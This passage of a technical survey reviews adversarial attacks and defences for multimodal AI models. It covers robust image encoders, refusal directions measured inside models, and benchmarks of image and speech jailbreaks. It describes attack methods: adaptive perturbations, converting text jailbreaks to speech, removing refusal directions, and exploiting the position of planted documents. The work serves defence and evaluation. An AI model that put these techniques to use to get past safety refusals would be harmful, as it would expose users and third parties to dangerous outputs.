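where φ_Org is the original CLIP encoder. The developer finds the alteration that moves the embedding furthest from where the original encoder placed the clean picture, then trains the new encoder to bring it back. This needs no labels, and it controls length as well as direction. It also keeps clean embeddings close to their old positions, so a developer can swap the new encoder into a finished chatbot without retraining the rest.

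The swap takes little computation. Schlarmann and colleagues trained for two passes over ImageNet, which they estimate took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. CLIP's training processed 400 million pictures 32 times each, or 12.8 billion in all. ImageNet has about 1.28 million pictures, and each pass processes every picture 11 times, ten for the attack steps and one for the update. Two passes therefore come to about 28 million, or about 0.2% of CLIP's total.

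The table gives LLaVA's average score on two captioning tests and two question-answering tests. The budget after each method's name is the one used in training.

| Image encoder | No attack | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

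FARE was better than TeCoA in every column at the same training budget. The comparison is fair because Schlarmann and colleagues first improved TeCoA's training. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) points out that the original version used a two-step attack at 1/255, and that ten steps over fewer passes worked better. The result was less clear on OpenFlamingo, where the TeCoA encoder trained at 2/255 scored 13.3 when tested at 4/255, and its FARE counterpart scored 11.9.

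Even the best encoder in the table lost more than half of its clean score at 4/255. It is much harder for an attacker to cause one particular output, such as a caption telling the user to visit a website, than to cause some mistake, and FARE did much better against attacks of this kind. Schlarmann and colleagues found that encoders trained at 4/255 fully resisted them at that budget.

### Small heads on frozen encoders

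TeCoA and FARE retrain the image encoder. To protect bind-style models without changing their encoders, Liao and colleagues attached a small network, called a head, to the output of each UniBind encoder. The head h takes the embedding φ(x) and returns a corrected one.

In the first of two training stages, the head learns to copy clean embeddings by minimising ‖h(φ(x)) − φ(x)‖². In the second, it learns from inputs attacked at 8/255, using one of three losses.

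The first loss follows FARE and minimises ‖h(φ(z)) − h₀(φ(x))‖², where z is the attacked input and h₀ is a fixed copy of the head from the first stage. The head therefore learns to undo the movement the attack caused.

The second follows TeCoA and uses labels. It minimises −log [ exp(cos(h(φ(z)), c⁺)) / Σₖ exp(cos(h(φ(z)), cₖ)) ], where cₖ is a fixed embedding for class k and c⁺ is the one for the correct class.

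The third is contrastive. It puts clean and attacked inputs in one batch and, for each item i, minimises −log [ Σ exp(sᵢⱼ) over items j of the same class / Σ exp(sᵢⱼ) over all other items ], where sᵢⱼ is the similarity of two corrected embeddings divided by a temperature. This pulls together the embeddings of items in the same class, whether clean or attacked.

Training changes only the heads, which hold less than 1% of the model's parameters. Most training runs took under three hours on one consumer graphics card, but training on video took about 16. Liao and colleagues judged that the labelled loss offered the best trade-off, and the table shows its accuracy.

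| Modality | UniBind, no attack | With head, no attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (ImageNet) | 82.9% | 63.8% | 9.3% | 5.9% | 4.7% |
| Video (UCF-101) | 74.3% | 51.1% | 48.5% | 48.9% | 48.7% |
| Audio | 70.6% | 40.1% | 35.4% | 45.6% | 48.3% |
| Point clouds | 71.8% | 31.0% | 53.4% | 60.0% | 61.5% |
| Thermal images | 72.9% | 74.5% | 93.0% | 97.6% | 98.6% |

### Accuracy that rises with the attack

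The figures in the thermal row can't be robust accuracies. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can use any perturbation allowed at 2/255, or none at all, so robust accuracy can't rise with the budget or exceed clean accuracy, which is 74.5% for this model. At 8/255, the model got at least 24% of the test pictures wrong when they were clean but right when they were attacked.

The most likely explanation is that the attacks targeted the frozen encoder and did not account for the head. Liao and colleagues define their test attack as one that fools the frozen classifier, and they generated the training pairs in advance. Their formulas include the head in the attack, but an attack optimized through the trained head should not have produced these numbers.

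The head may have learned to reverse UniBind's answers on attacked thermal images. Without a head, UniBind's accuracy under attack was 8.9%, 1.6% and 0.2% at the three budgets. The thermal test has only two labels, so reversing every answer would give 91.1%, 98.4% and 99.8%, close to the 93.0%, 97.6% and 98.6% that the head achieved. Stronger attacks are therefore easier to reverse. The head would also need to distinguish attacked images from clean ones. That seems feasible, since stronger attacks leave a clearer mark and a plot by Liao and colleagues shows clean and attacked thermal images in distinct regions of the embedding space.

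An adaptive attacker would compute the gradient through the encoder and the head together. The head is a small differentiable network, so this adds almost no computation to the attack. The head also can't recover information the encoder has lost. If an attack gives a picture of a dog the same embedding as a picture of a car, the head must return the same answer for both. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing the encoders may not be enough when an attack badly corrupts the embedding.

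The results for audio and point clouds have the same fault to a lesser degree. The contrastive loss gave a more believable result on images. Clean accuracy stayed at about 83%, and accuracy under attack at 2/255 rose from 4.0% to 14.5%, though it was only 5.3% at 8/255. An adaptive attack could still lower those figures. Rerunning the same tests through the heads would settle the question. Until someone does that, the study is weak evidence that a head can protect a fragile encoder.

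### Adding text anchors

RLBind returns to retraining the encoders themselves, and combines the two older ideas. Lu first applied FARE to LanguageBind's encoders for images, audio, thermal images and video. A second stage then trains each encoder with labels, using the loss

CE(clean) + CE(attacked) + λ · (1/C) Σᵢ |e · tᵢ − e′ · tᵢ|²

Here e and e′ are the embeddings of the clean and attacked input, and tᵢ is the fixed text embedding of class i out of C. CE is the cross-entropy, the −log term that TeCoA also uses. The first two terms train the encoder to predict the correct label with and without an attack. The last term, weighted by λ, penalizes any change the attack causes in the input's similarity to each class name, including the wrong ones.

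The table shows accuracy on unaltered inputs and then under attack at 2/255, for the version trained at that budget.

| Modality | LanguageBind | After the FARE stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 74.1% → 9.1% | 70.6% → 42.5% | 75.4% → 56.8% |
| Audio | 94.8% → 19.5% | 88.3% → 38.5% | 88.5% → 41.3% |
| Video | 42.7% → 1.2% | 39.6% → 18.5% | 45.3% → 31.6% |
| Thermal images | 81.7% → 23.9% | 68.6% → 48.7% | 90.0% → 90.0% |

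For images, audio and video, accuracy falls as the attack budget grows, as expected. The defence is also in the encoder's own weights, so an attacker has no separate component to get around, and a white-box attack on the trained encoder is already adaptive. Lu tested only with APGD, which also supplied the training attacks, so a wider set of attacks might reveal further weaknesses.

Audio gained the least from the full method. At 4/255, its accuracy rose from 14.3% to 18.0%, while image accuracy rose from 2.8% to 28.5%. Most of the audio gain at 2/255 came from the FARE stage, and the second stage added 2.75 points, which is 11 recordings if the test set held 400, as in an ordinary split of this dataset.

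### Eighteen pictures out of twenty

RLBind's thermal accuracy is 90.00% with no attack and under attacks of 2/255 and 4/255. Lu tested the second stage on ten examples per class, and the thermal dataset has two classes, so the model classified 18 of 20 images correctly each time. The version trained at 4/255 scored 85.00%, or 17 out of 20, in all three conditions.

Twenty pictures are too few to support a claim of near-perfect robustness. With 18 successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%, and each picture changes the score by five percentage points. Lu tested the FARE stage on the full test set, so the apparent gain from 48.7% to 90.0% compares two different samples. The 48.7% figure is also doubtful, because both versions of the FARE stage scored between 48% and 49% at both budgets, roughly what a model would get by giving every picture the same label if the classes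 were about equal in size.

The other samples are larger. The ImageNet sample has ten pictures per class, or 10,000 in total, and the video percentages are consistent with a test of 190 clips. These samples are large enough to show that training helped, though the video figure of 31.6% could easily be off by six or seven points.

Nearly all of the second stage's benefit came from adversarial training with labels, the idea behind TeCoA. Lu credits the alignment to text anchors with a "pivotal role", but tests of each part of the loss don't support this. On images, training with only the clean labels gave 26.7% accuracy at 2/255. Adding the attacked labels raised this to 56.1%, and then adding the alignment term raised it to 56.8%, a difference of 64 images in 10,000. In the version trained at 4/255, the alignment term added 2.1 points at 2/255 and 0.4 at 4/255.

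Updating all the weights of the image encoder made a far greater difference. Most of Lu's experiments used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. In the version trained at a budget of 4/255, switching from LoRA to full retraining raised accuracy at that budget from 33.2% to 57.5% and clean accuracy from 79.1% to 83.2%. A full set of experiments took about three days on eight virtual GPUs.

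RLBind made images more robust while raising clean accuracy from 74.1% to 75.4%, but its second stage trains on labelled examples from the same dataset as the test, which improves accuracy with or without attacks. The same training with clean labels alone reached 79.8%, so making the encoder robust lowered clean accuracy by 4.4 points. RLBind may also share TeCoA's first weakness, because it too trains on a fixed list of classes, and Lu didn't test the finished encoders on other datasets.

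### Starting from an encoder that was never fragile

All these methods make an existing encoder more robust, and FARE also keeps its embeddings close to those of the original CLIP. In June 2026, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* tested what happens without that constraint by training LLaVA with image encoders that had been adversarially trained from the start on image-text pairs from the web.

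They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The attacks in the table had full access to the model and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Image encoder in LLaVA | Captions, no attack | Captions, attacked | Questions, no attack | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
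| Trained on ImageNet attacks only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| Pretrained on web-scale attacks | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with chatbot also trained on attacks | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The web-scale encoder has the same size and design as the original CLIP, so size doesn't explain its lead over FARE. The ImageNet-only encoder is smaller, which may explain part of its poor result. Two larger encoders give better evidence that language matters. They had the same kind of web-scale pretraining, followed by adversarial training on ImageNet labels, and scored 32.9 and 34.4 on attacked captions, below the smaller web-scale encoder that didn't have the extra step. The narrow final training probably weakened their match with language.

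The last row adds adversarial training of the chatbot. The loss is the usual one for a language model, −Σ log P(next token), computed on a picture altered to make the correct answer unlikely. The training updates the language model and the component that connects it to the image encoder, which stays fixed. This helped only because the encoder was already robust. The same training on LLaVA with the original CLIP cut the clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8, and the strong attack still reduced performance to zero. Also updating the robust encoder lowered the attacked caption score from 43.5 to 35.1.

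FARE's measured robustness depends heavily on the attack. A single run of APGD at 8/255 left its caption score at 39.0, three times the 13.0 left by the stronger attack in the table. The stronger attack tries several correct answers in turn, then repeats the search at higher numerical precision on images that withstand the earlier attempts. The web-scale encoder's score fell from 64.1 to 41.6 between the same two tests. Targeted attacks, which FARE had resisted at 4/255, again largely succeeded against it at 8/255, while the models built on the web-scale encoder resisted them.

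Training against small perturbations also reduced jailbreaks through altered pictures, although none of the training involved harmful requests. The test paired altered pictures with about 1,200 prompts designed to draw out toxic text. With alterations of 16/255, the original model gave 573 toxic answers, the FARE model 274 and the fully trained model 196. With visible alterations of 128/255, the original model gave 541, the FARE model did worse with 626, and the fully trained model gave 261.

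The researchers used publicly available encoders, so others had already done the web-scale pretraining. That pretraining takes a lot of computation even without adversarial training, and an adversarial training step with a three-step attack needs about four times the computation of an ordinary one. If a developer has only CLIP to start from, FARE still needs far less computation.

### Random noise at the moment of use

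The same study tried a defence that needs no training, adding random noise to each picture before LLaVA processed it with the ordinary CLIP encoder. Scores under the strong attack rose from nearly zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, with little loss on unaltered pictures.

Attacked embeddings appear to be unstable, so random noise tends to move them back towards the clean embeddings. Noise raised the average cosine similarity between an attacked image's features and those of its clean original from 0.53 to 0.71. For the fully trained robust model, the similarity was already about 0.95, and noise hardly changed it.

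These attacks were partly adaptive. To account for the noise, they averaged the gradient over many noisy copies of the picture, so that the perturbation would work for most of them. The defence still worked against these attacks, but the study reports that the defence's benefit does not extend to a fully adaptive white-box attacker, and recommends it only where the attacker doesn't know what processing takes place. JPEG compression similarly protected ImageBind only until the attackers took it into account.

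Changing the prompt's wording helped even less. Warning the model that its image might be manipulated brought marginal gains with an ordinary encoder and somewhat larger gains with a robust one.

### The price on ordinary inputs

Robust training lowers clean scores more on some tasks than on others, so the average understates the loss on the tasks most affected. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, LLaVA with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 lost 8% of its score on general questions about images and 26% on questions that require reading text in them. With the TeCoA encoder, it lost 15% and 44%. Reading text depends on fine detail, and an encoder that learns to ignore small pixel changes may well lose some of that detail.

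The web-scale encoder lost less accuracy than FARE on the 2026 study's reading test, scoring 39.0% against FARE's 31.0%, while the original CLIP scored 42.9%. A larger encoder from the same family scored 100.0 on clean captions, close to the original's 100.3, and 44.2 under the strong attack. Scale and data can apparently remove most of the average loss, at least when the robust model can be larger than the original.

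Robust training can weaken a model in ways that don't show up on clean pictures. Between the mildest and the heaviest fog, the caption score of the original model fell by 14%, that of the web-scale model by 61% and that of the FARE model by 84%. As contrast faded, the original model's score fell by 31% and the scores of both robust models fell by about 94%. The robust models performed better with JPEG compression, which makes small local changes like those they were trained on. A developer who replaces CLIP with a robust encoder in an outdoor camera may make it harder to attack but less reliable in bad weather.

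### What has been trained for

Pictures have received most of the attention, and only two of the methods described here go further.

| Modality | Defended by |
|---|---|
| Images | TeCoA, FARE, calibration heads, RLBind, web-scale pretraining |
| Audio, video, thermal images | Calibration heads, RLBind |
| Point clouds, event cameras | Calibration heads |
| Depth maps | None of these |
| Text | None of these |

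Given the doubts about the heads and the thermal test, RLBind's audio and video results are the only usable evidence beyond images. There are no depth results, even though LanguageBind has a depth encoder.

Text is the more serious gap because nearly everything else is anchored to it. TeCoA, the heads and RLBind all keep the text embeddings fixed, and FARE doesn't use them. None of this training has therefore changed the encoder that processes the caption in a search or the description stored beside a picture, either of which an attacker might be able to alter. Some researchers have worked on both the image and text sides of image-text models, and Liao and colleagues and Lu each cite such a method.

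Attacks on text do matter for encoders with robust vision. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested TeCoA and its successors on retrieval with altered captions. On one test, TeCoA scored 24.0 when only the caption was attacked, 10.5 when separate attacks altered the caption and the picture, and 27.8 under an attack meant to coordinate the two. An attacker who controls both can leave the picture alone, so with equal budgets the strongest coordinated attack would leave a score of at most 24.0. This test, too, therefore missed more damaging perturbations.

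None of the bind-style training experiments tested attacks on two modalities at once. For independent encoders, the 2γ bound could cover such attacks without new training if researchers knew how far an attack can move each trained encoder's embeddings. Lu, like Liao and colleagues, mainly reports accuracy against fixed class embeddings, so their results don't show how a perturbed recording's embedding would compare with a perturbed picture's.

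Systems that mix their inputs have no such shortcut. In the 2026 study, LLaVA used two image encoders at once, one robust and one ordinary. With the robust encoder alone, it averaged 53.6 on three tests under an attack at 4/255. Adding the original CLIP raised the clean score from 66.6 to 85.5 but cut the attacked score to 12.7, close to the 10.0 that CLIP scored alone. Both encoders received the same picture, so the setup does not quite match a robust image encoder paired with a fragile audio one, but the weaker encoder limited robustness in every pair tested.

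## Measurements inside language models that take text, images and sound

A chatbot that learned from text to refuse harmful requests must also refuse them in pictures and speech if it is to be equally safe with all three. With open models, researchers can record the vectors at every layer and look for the point where the refusals fail to transfer.

### The same request with and without a picture

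*MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 972 harmful requests from the MM-SafetyBench benchmark, which has a text-only version of each request and a version that moves part of the request into an image. All six models tested refused the version with an image less often.

| Model | Refused as text | Refused as text and image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 41.6% | 0.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4% | 4.0% |
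| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.0% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% |

The four open models usually understood the harmful requests that they did not refuse. Between 83% and 98% of their answers to these requests were classified as addressing the harmful request at least partly, so missing the harmful meaning in the picture does not explain most of these failures to refuse.

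The size of the gap is less certain. In a later test on 772 of the same illustrated requests, LLaVA without any defence refused 25.4%, or about 196. In the table, it refused only 6 of all 972. The two figures must be based on different definitions of a refusal. The instructions for the later test count an answer as a refusal even if it only describes the picture.

### A refusal mechanism that pictures often fail to trigger

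To find out why the open models refused less, Zhang, Li and colleagues recorded the vector at the last token of each prompt, in the layer where safe and harmful text differed most. They then computed a safety direction from text alone:

d = (μ_refused − μ_safe) / ‖μ_refused − μ_safe‖

Here μ_refused is the average vector for harmful prompts that the model refused, and μ_safe is the average for safe prompts. They then added m·d to the vectors of 20 safe prompts and, for each one, found the smallest m that made the model refuse. The median of these values, τ, is the refusal boundary. They estimated τ separately for text-only and illustrated prompts.

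Adding τ·d to the vectors of 50 safe prompts with pictures made the models refuse 68–92% of them. Adding a vector of the same length in the opposite direction made them refuse 0–8%, and adding one at right angles to d made them refuse 0–18%. Because τ is a median, adding τ·d should make a model refuse about half of the safe prompts anyway, so the comparison between directions is more informative than the 68–92% rate alone. It shows that a direction learned from text can still trigger refusals when the prompt includes a picture.

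Harmful illustrated prompts often fell short of the boundary. In Qwen2.5-VL, 91.6% of harmful text prompts lay beyond it, compared with 42.6% of illustrated ones. In LLaVA, the shares were 31.9% for text prompts and zero for illustrated ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that the refusal mechanism is intact, but pictures shift the internal representation so that harmful prompts don't trigger it.

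A shift could mean two things. When training their correction, they measure each prompt's position along d relative to the average safe prompt of the same kind:

s(x) = (e(x) − μ_safe) · d

where e(x) is the prompt's vector. If adding a picture moved every vector by the same amount, that amount would cancel out and s(x) would not change. By this measure, a uniform shift can't explain the missing refusals. Either harmful illustrated prompts differ less from safe ones along d, or the model needs a longer push before it refuses.

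D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, found a uniform shift towards refusal. In Gemma 3, both safe and harmful images lay far along the refusal direction learned from text. They estimated this shared shift from randomly coloured images and subtracted it, which left harmful images closer to refused text and safe images closer to accepted text.

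Strengthening the refusal direction after this subtraction raised the refusal rate for harmful images from 0.2–22.9% to 43.3–78.5% across five newer models. The rate for safe images stayed at or below 10.3%. Without the subtraction, Molmo2 refused 97% of harmful images but also 99% of safe ones. Four models kept their accuracy on MMMU, a test of visual reasoning, but Qwen3.5's fell from 50.8% to 38.2%.

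*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) provides further support. Adding directions from refused text made Qwen3-VL and another version of Gemma 3 more likely to refuse risky image-and-text prompts that they had previously answered.

### Moving harmful prompts across the boundary

MMAligner, the correction that Zhang, Li and colleagues propose, retrains a model so that harmful illustrated prompts land just beyond the refusal boundary. With δ = s(x) − τ, the training minimises a weighted sum of two terms for each harmful prompt:

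log(1 + e^(−δ)) and max(0, δ)²

The first term is large when a prompt falls short of the boundary, and the second grows when a prompt goes too far past it. Other terms keep the vectors of safe prompts close to their original values. Training used 200 pairs of prompts and took about 0.1 GPU-hours.

The four models then refused 99.2–100% of the 772 harmful prompts kept for testing. Average scores on two general benchmarks fell by about 1.1% and 1.6%, and no model refused more than 3.3% of a set of harmless prompts. On a separate benchmark of everyday risks, the average refusal rate rose from 23.75% to 75%, so the correction also worked on new material, but less completely.

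Reactivating text safety can't fully explain the result. If the correction only gave illustrated prompts the protection that text already had, LLaVA would refuse about 42% of them instead of 100%. The training apparently taught it to refuse requests it would still answer in text. Its refusal rates on two other sets of text-only requests changed by no more than three percentage points, so LLaVA may now be safer with pictures than without them.

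Zhang, Li and colleagues also attacked the corrected models with image perturbations of up to 8/255, designed to reduce the position along d. At most 5% of these attacks produced harmful answers. But the search took only ten steps, and the researchers attribute the models' resistance partly to the weakness of the gradients reaching the image. A longer or better search might succeed, as it did against the FARE encoder.

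### What measurements of speech can and cannot show

In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) tested whether refusals of spoken requests rely on the same mechanism. They used 588 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on a similar subject. They measured how much more likely the model was to start its answer with a refusal such as "I'm sorry" than with a word such as "Sure".

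Replacing each internal vector x with x − (x · r)r, then restoring its original length, removes the refusal direction r. Doing this at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-Omni's 28 layers lowered the average preference for refusal from 6.85 to −0.25. Doing the same where the audio encoder connects to the language model had almost no effect. A direction computed from typed prompts was 99% as effective on speech as one computed from speech. In this model, refusal of spoken requests therefore seems to depend largely on the refusal mechanism learned from text.

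Their other results show that such measurements can easily mislead, because a layer can contain information that the model does not depend on there. At layer 8, a probe (a simple classifier) could separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, yet removing the direction there changed the preference by only 0.10.

The effect also depends on the choice of harmless prompts. When Foo and Lee replaced the original templated prompts with naturally written ones, the effect at layer 16 fell from 7.10 to 1.79. Much of the original direction may therefore have reflected wording rather than harm.

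A change in the first word may also not affect the answer. Removing the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but only 10% of Ultravox's and none of DeSTA2.5's, even though the preference for refusal fell by a similar amount in all three. Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started with stronger preferences for refusal, which may partly explain the difference.

These results are relevant to *AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a "risk-to-refusal gap" in six audio models. Probes could distinguish successful jailbreaks from harmless requests, while the probability of a refusal stayed near zero. Some jailbreaks contain several speakers or distorted sound, so a probe may partly detect the style of the attack. The finding therefore doesn't prove that the models detected the harm and failed to refuse.

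Their intervention, AEGIS, is stronger evidence. When a detector in the middle layers signals danger, AEGIS activates small added components in later layers that make refusal more likely. It cut the average rate of unsafe answers from 17.9% to 0.4%, or to 2.6% on collections of jailbreaks it was not trained on. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 6.3 points on average, and Voxtral's rose from 3.2% to 10.9%. Liao, Chiu and colleagues did not test attacks designed to defeat AEGIS itself.

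Studies differ on how well text safety carries over to speech. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) reports that models refuse harmful requests about as often in speech as in text, but often fail when only the sound reveals the danger, for example through the speaker's voice or surroundings. *RedVox* (2026) found speech to be the most vulnerable setting. Adding silence or noise to a typed request raised harmful answers by up to 20 points in Voxtral. Since silence adds no meaning, the presence of audio must itself affect how the model processes the text.

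### When speech inherits the weaknesses of text

Speech can also match text so closely that it inherits text's weaknesses. Chen and colleagues tested this on five omni-modal models with the 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench, scoring answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). Answers to plain requests averaged 0.04 when the requests were typed and 0.05 when they were spoken, so by this measure the models' basic safety carried over to speech.

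Three text jailbreak methods averaged 0.71 to 0.87. When a speech generator read the same prompts aloud, the methods averaged 0.45 to 0.70. Four attacks designed for audio averaged 0.23 to 0.62. The two highest-scoring audio attacks also required typed text, and the two that used sound alone scored 0.23 and 0.24.

An attacker who can only send audio to a model can prepare text jailbreaks on a different model and then convert them to speech. Chen and colleagues prepared theirs on Qwen3-Omni, and the spoken versions averaged 0.48 to 0.71 on the other four models. The audio-only attacks averaged 0.21 and 0.27 on those models. The comparison favours the text jailbreaks because it includes only prompts that had worked well on Qwen3-Omni, more than 70 per method. Even if every discarded prompt had scored zero, the weakest text method would have averaged about 0.34.

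For two models, Chen and colleagues also estimated the divergence between typed and spoken prompts on which their transfer theorem depends.

| Model and type of text jailbreak | Divergence | Harm score, typed | Harm score, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, persuasion | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, automated strategies | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, special formatting | 3.33 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
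| InteractiveOmni, persuasion | 3.40 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| InteractiveOmni, automated strategies | 3.13 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| InteractiveOmni, special formatting | 3.37 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The scores fell most in InteractiveOmni, where speech and text were poorly aligned. But the divergence only roughly predicts how far the score falls. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the score fell by about the same amount at a divergence of 0.22 as at 3.33. The high divergence for special formatting may also reflect a change in the request itself, because reading a prompt aloud loses punctuation and line breaks.

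Despite its poor alignment, InteractiveOmni also gave no clear refusal to 92–96% of the spoken jailbreaks, so its lower scores probably reflect a poorer understanding of the requests. Two attacks designed for audio still scored 0.63 and 0.69 on it.

### The same passage as text and as an image

Models can also treat the same facts differently depending on their form. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, asked 13 models questions and kept those to which a model gave the same answer five times. They then supplied a passage that contradicted the answer, either as text or as an image of the same text. If f_I and f_T are the rates at which a model adopts the passage's answer from the image and from the text, their measure of preference is

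G = 100 × (f_I − f_T) / (f_I + f_T)

On one dataset, ConflictQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a G of 42.86, which means it adopted the passage's answer 2.5 times as often from an image as from text. Most of the open models had G values within 10 points of zero. On the other dataset, the smaller LLaVA model had a G of −34.17, which means it adopted the passage's answer more often from text.

Lee and colleagues gave models a text and an image that contradicted both each other and the model's own answer. The order of the two often mattered more than their modality. On ConflictQA, 8 of the 13 models changed their preferred modality when the order changed, and 7 of those 8 favoured whichever came second. InternVL3-8B's preference score went from −93.03 with the image first to 58.77 with the text first. An attacker who can insert a document could therefore benefit from choosing its position as well as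 its format.

Part of the difference arises before the language model receives the image. Qwen2.5-VL's G fell from 9.71 to −37.23 when Lee and colleagues prepared its images the way LLaVA does. The drop may reflect how legible the passage was as well as how much the model trusted it, because a model that can't read the passage will also tend to keep its own answer.

The remedies worked poorly. Asking GPT-5.4 to consider both forms increased its preference for images from 1.80 to 71.26 when the image came first. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL on conflicting evidence reduced its preference for images from 73.82 to 52.04 when the text came first, but hardly changed its preference for text when the image came first. Steering and a second training method mostly shifted preferences towards text instead of making them more balanced.

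The same inconsistency affects safety. In three open models, putting a whole harmful instruction in an image raised attack success by an average of 6.99 points over four other ways of presenting the request, and by 11.60 points over text alone.

### Telling the failures apart

When a model aligns another modality poorly with text, a harmful request in that modality can get past safeguards that work on text, while close alignment can let a text jailbreak work in the other modality too. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B has both problems. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it gave no clear refusal to 2% of plain typed requests and 20% of spoken ones, so at least 18 of the 100 requests avoided refusal only in speech. Few of those answers can have been very harmful, since the average harm score was 0.04. With each text jailbreak method, the model failed to refuse at least 97% of typed prompts and 93% of spoken ones,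 so at least 90% of the requests avoided refusal in both forms.

A developer therefore first needs to record whether the model refuses each request as text and as a picture or recording. If it answers a harmful request in both forms, the developer has to improve its text safety, because aligning the two forms more closely would only preserve the failure. If it refuses the text but answers the picture or recording, the refusal has not carried over. In Zhang, Li and colleagues' main comparison, at least 64% of the illustrated requests that Qwen2.5-VL failed to refuse were ones it refused as text.

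If a model refuses a request in text but answers it as a picture or speech, the developer can first ask the model to repeat the request, to check that it understood. The developer can then measure the request's position along the refusal direction learned from text, compared with safe prompts in the same modality. If the request falls short of the refusal boundary, the developer can shift the model's activations along that direction. If this produces a written refusal and equal shifts in other directions don't, the refusal mechanism works but the request failed to trigger it. If the request is already past the boundary and the model still answers, the failure probably lies in a later layer, or the estimated boundary is wrong.

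An estimate of divergence can't replace these tests. Chen and colleagues also found low divergence for plain requests that the model refused in both forms, so a low value can occur when the model is safe in both forms as well as when it is vulnerable in both. Zhang, Li and colleagues made most of the other measurements, but they steered safe prompts, not the harmful ones that the model had failed to refuse, and they report average refusal rates instead of outcomes for each pair.

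## Benchmarks and tests of complete models across input combinations

To find out which input combinations are unsafe, a developer has to test the model with the same request in each one. Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Omni-SafetyBench* for 972 harmful requests in eight categories, including fraud and privacy violations. They turned the key phrase of each request into a generated picture or video, an image or video of the written words, or computer-generated speech, sometimes with added noise. Combining these with typed text gave 24 forms of every request, or 23,328 tests.

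| Modalities present | Number of forms |
|---|---|
| Text, image, video or audio alone | 4 |
| Image and text | 3 |
| Video and text | 3 |
| Audio and text | 2 |
| Image, audio and text | 6 |
| Video, audio and text | 6 |

The forms cover 9 of the 15 possible combinations of four modalities. Four of the six missing combinations contain both an image and a video. The other two pair sound with an image or a video but have no typed text. An assistant with a camera and a microphone receives this kind of input when its user only speaks. In the 12 joint audio-visual forms, the picture and the recording both carry the harmful phrase, so none of them pairs a harmful picture with a harmless recording.

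### Scoring safety and consistency

A model that can't make out a noisy recording may give a harmless answer by accident. Pan and colleagues therefore first ask a harmless question about the input's content and count the model's answer to the harmful request only if it understood the input. Five language models judge each answer by majority vote. On a sample of 500 answers, the majority vote matched human judgments of harmfulness 89.6% of the time.

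Let h be the share of understood requests that get a harmful answer, and r the share that the model explicitly refuses. The safety score for one form is

(1 − h)(1 + r/2) / 1.5

A model that refuses everything scores 1. A model that never refuses but never gives a harmful answer scores 0.67.

The consistency score measures how much safety varies with the form of the request. It is e^(−5σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the safety scores across forms. If a model scores 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50 on four forms, the mean is 0.70 and the squared deviations are 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04, which average 0.025. The standard deviation is √0.025, or about 0.158, so the consistency score is e^(−0.79), or about 0.45.

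A model that scored 0.30 on all four forms would have a perfect consistency score of 1, so consistency means little without the safety scores. Even when both are reported, a weak form can go unnoticed. A model with safety scores of 0.80 on 23 forms and 0.40 on the 24th would average 0.78 and have a consistency of 0.67. Pan and colleagues treat 0.6 as the threshold for a good result on both measures, so this model would pass, although an attacker could use the 24th form.

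### Results by model and combination

The table gives the share of understood requests that got a harmful answer, the consistency score, the safety score of each model's least safe form, and the combination that contained that form.

| Model | One modality | Two | Three | Consistency | Least safe form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% | 0.82 | Audio, text (0.71) |
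| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% | 0.79 | Image, audio, text (0.60) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.9% | 20.5% | 28.8% | 0.57 | Image, audio, text (0.49) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9% | 25.6% | 36.8% | 0.55 | Audio, text (0.37) |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% | 0.62 | Image, audio, text (0.52) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 18.4% | 28.8% | 33.5% | 0.72 | Image, audio, text (0.46) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 26.9% | 33.5% | 37.9% | 0.77 | Image, audio, text (0.44) |
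| VITA-1.5 | 5.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% | 0.42 | Image, text (0.35) |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.7% | 36.5% | 46.3% | 0.58 | Video, audio, text (0.33) |
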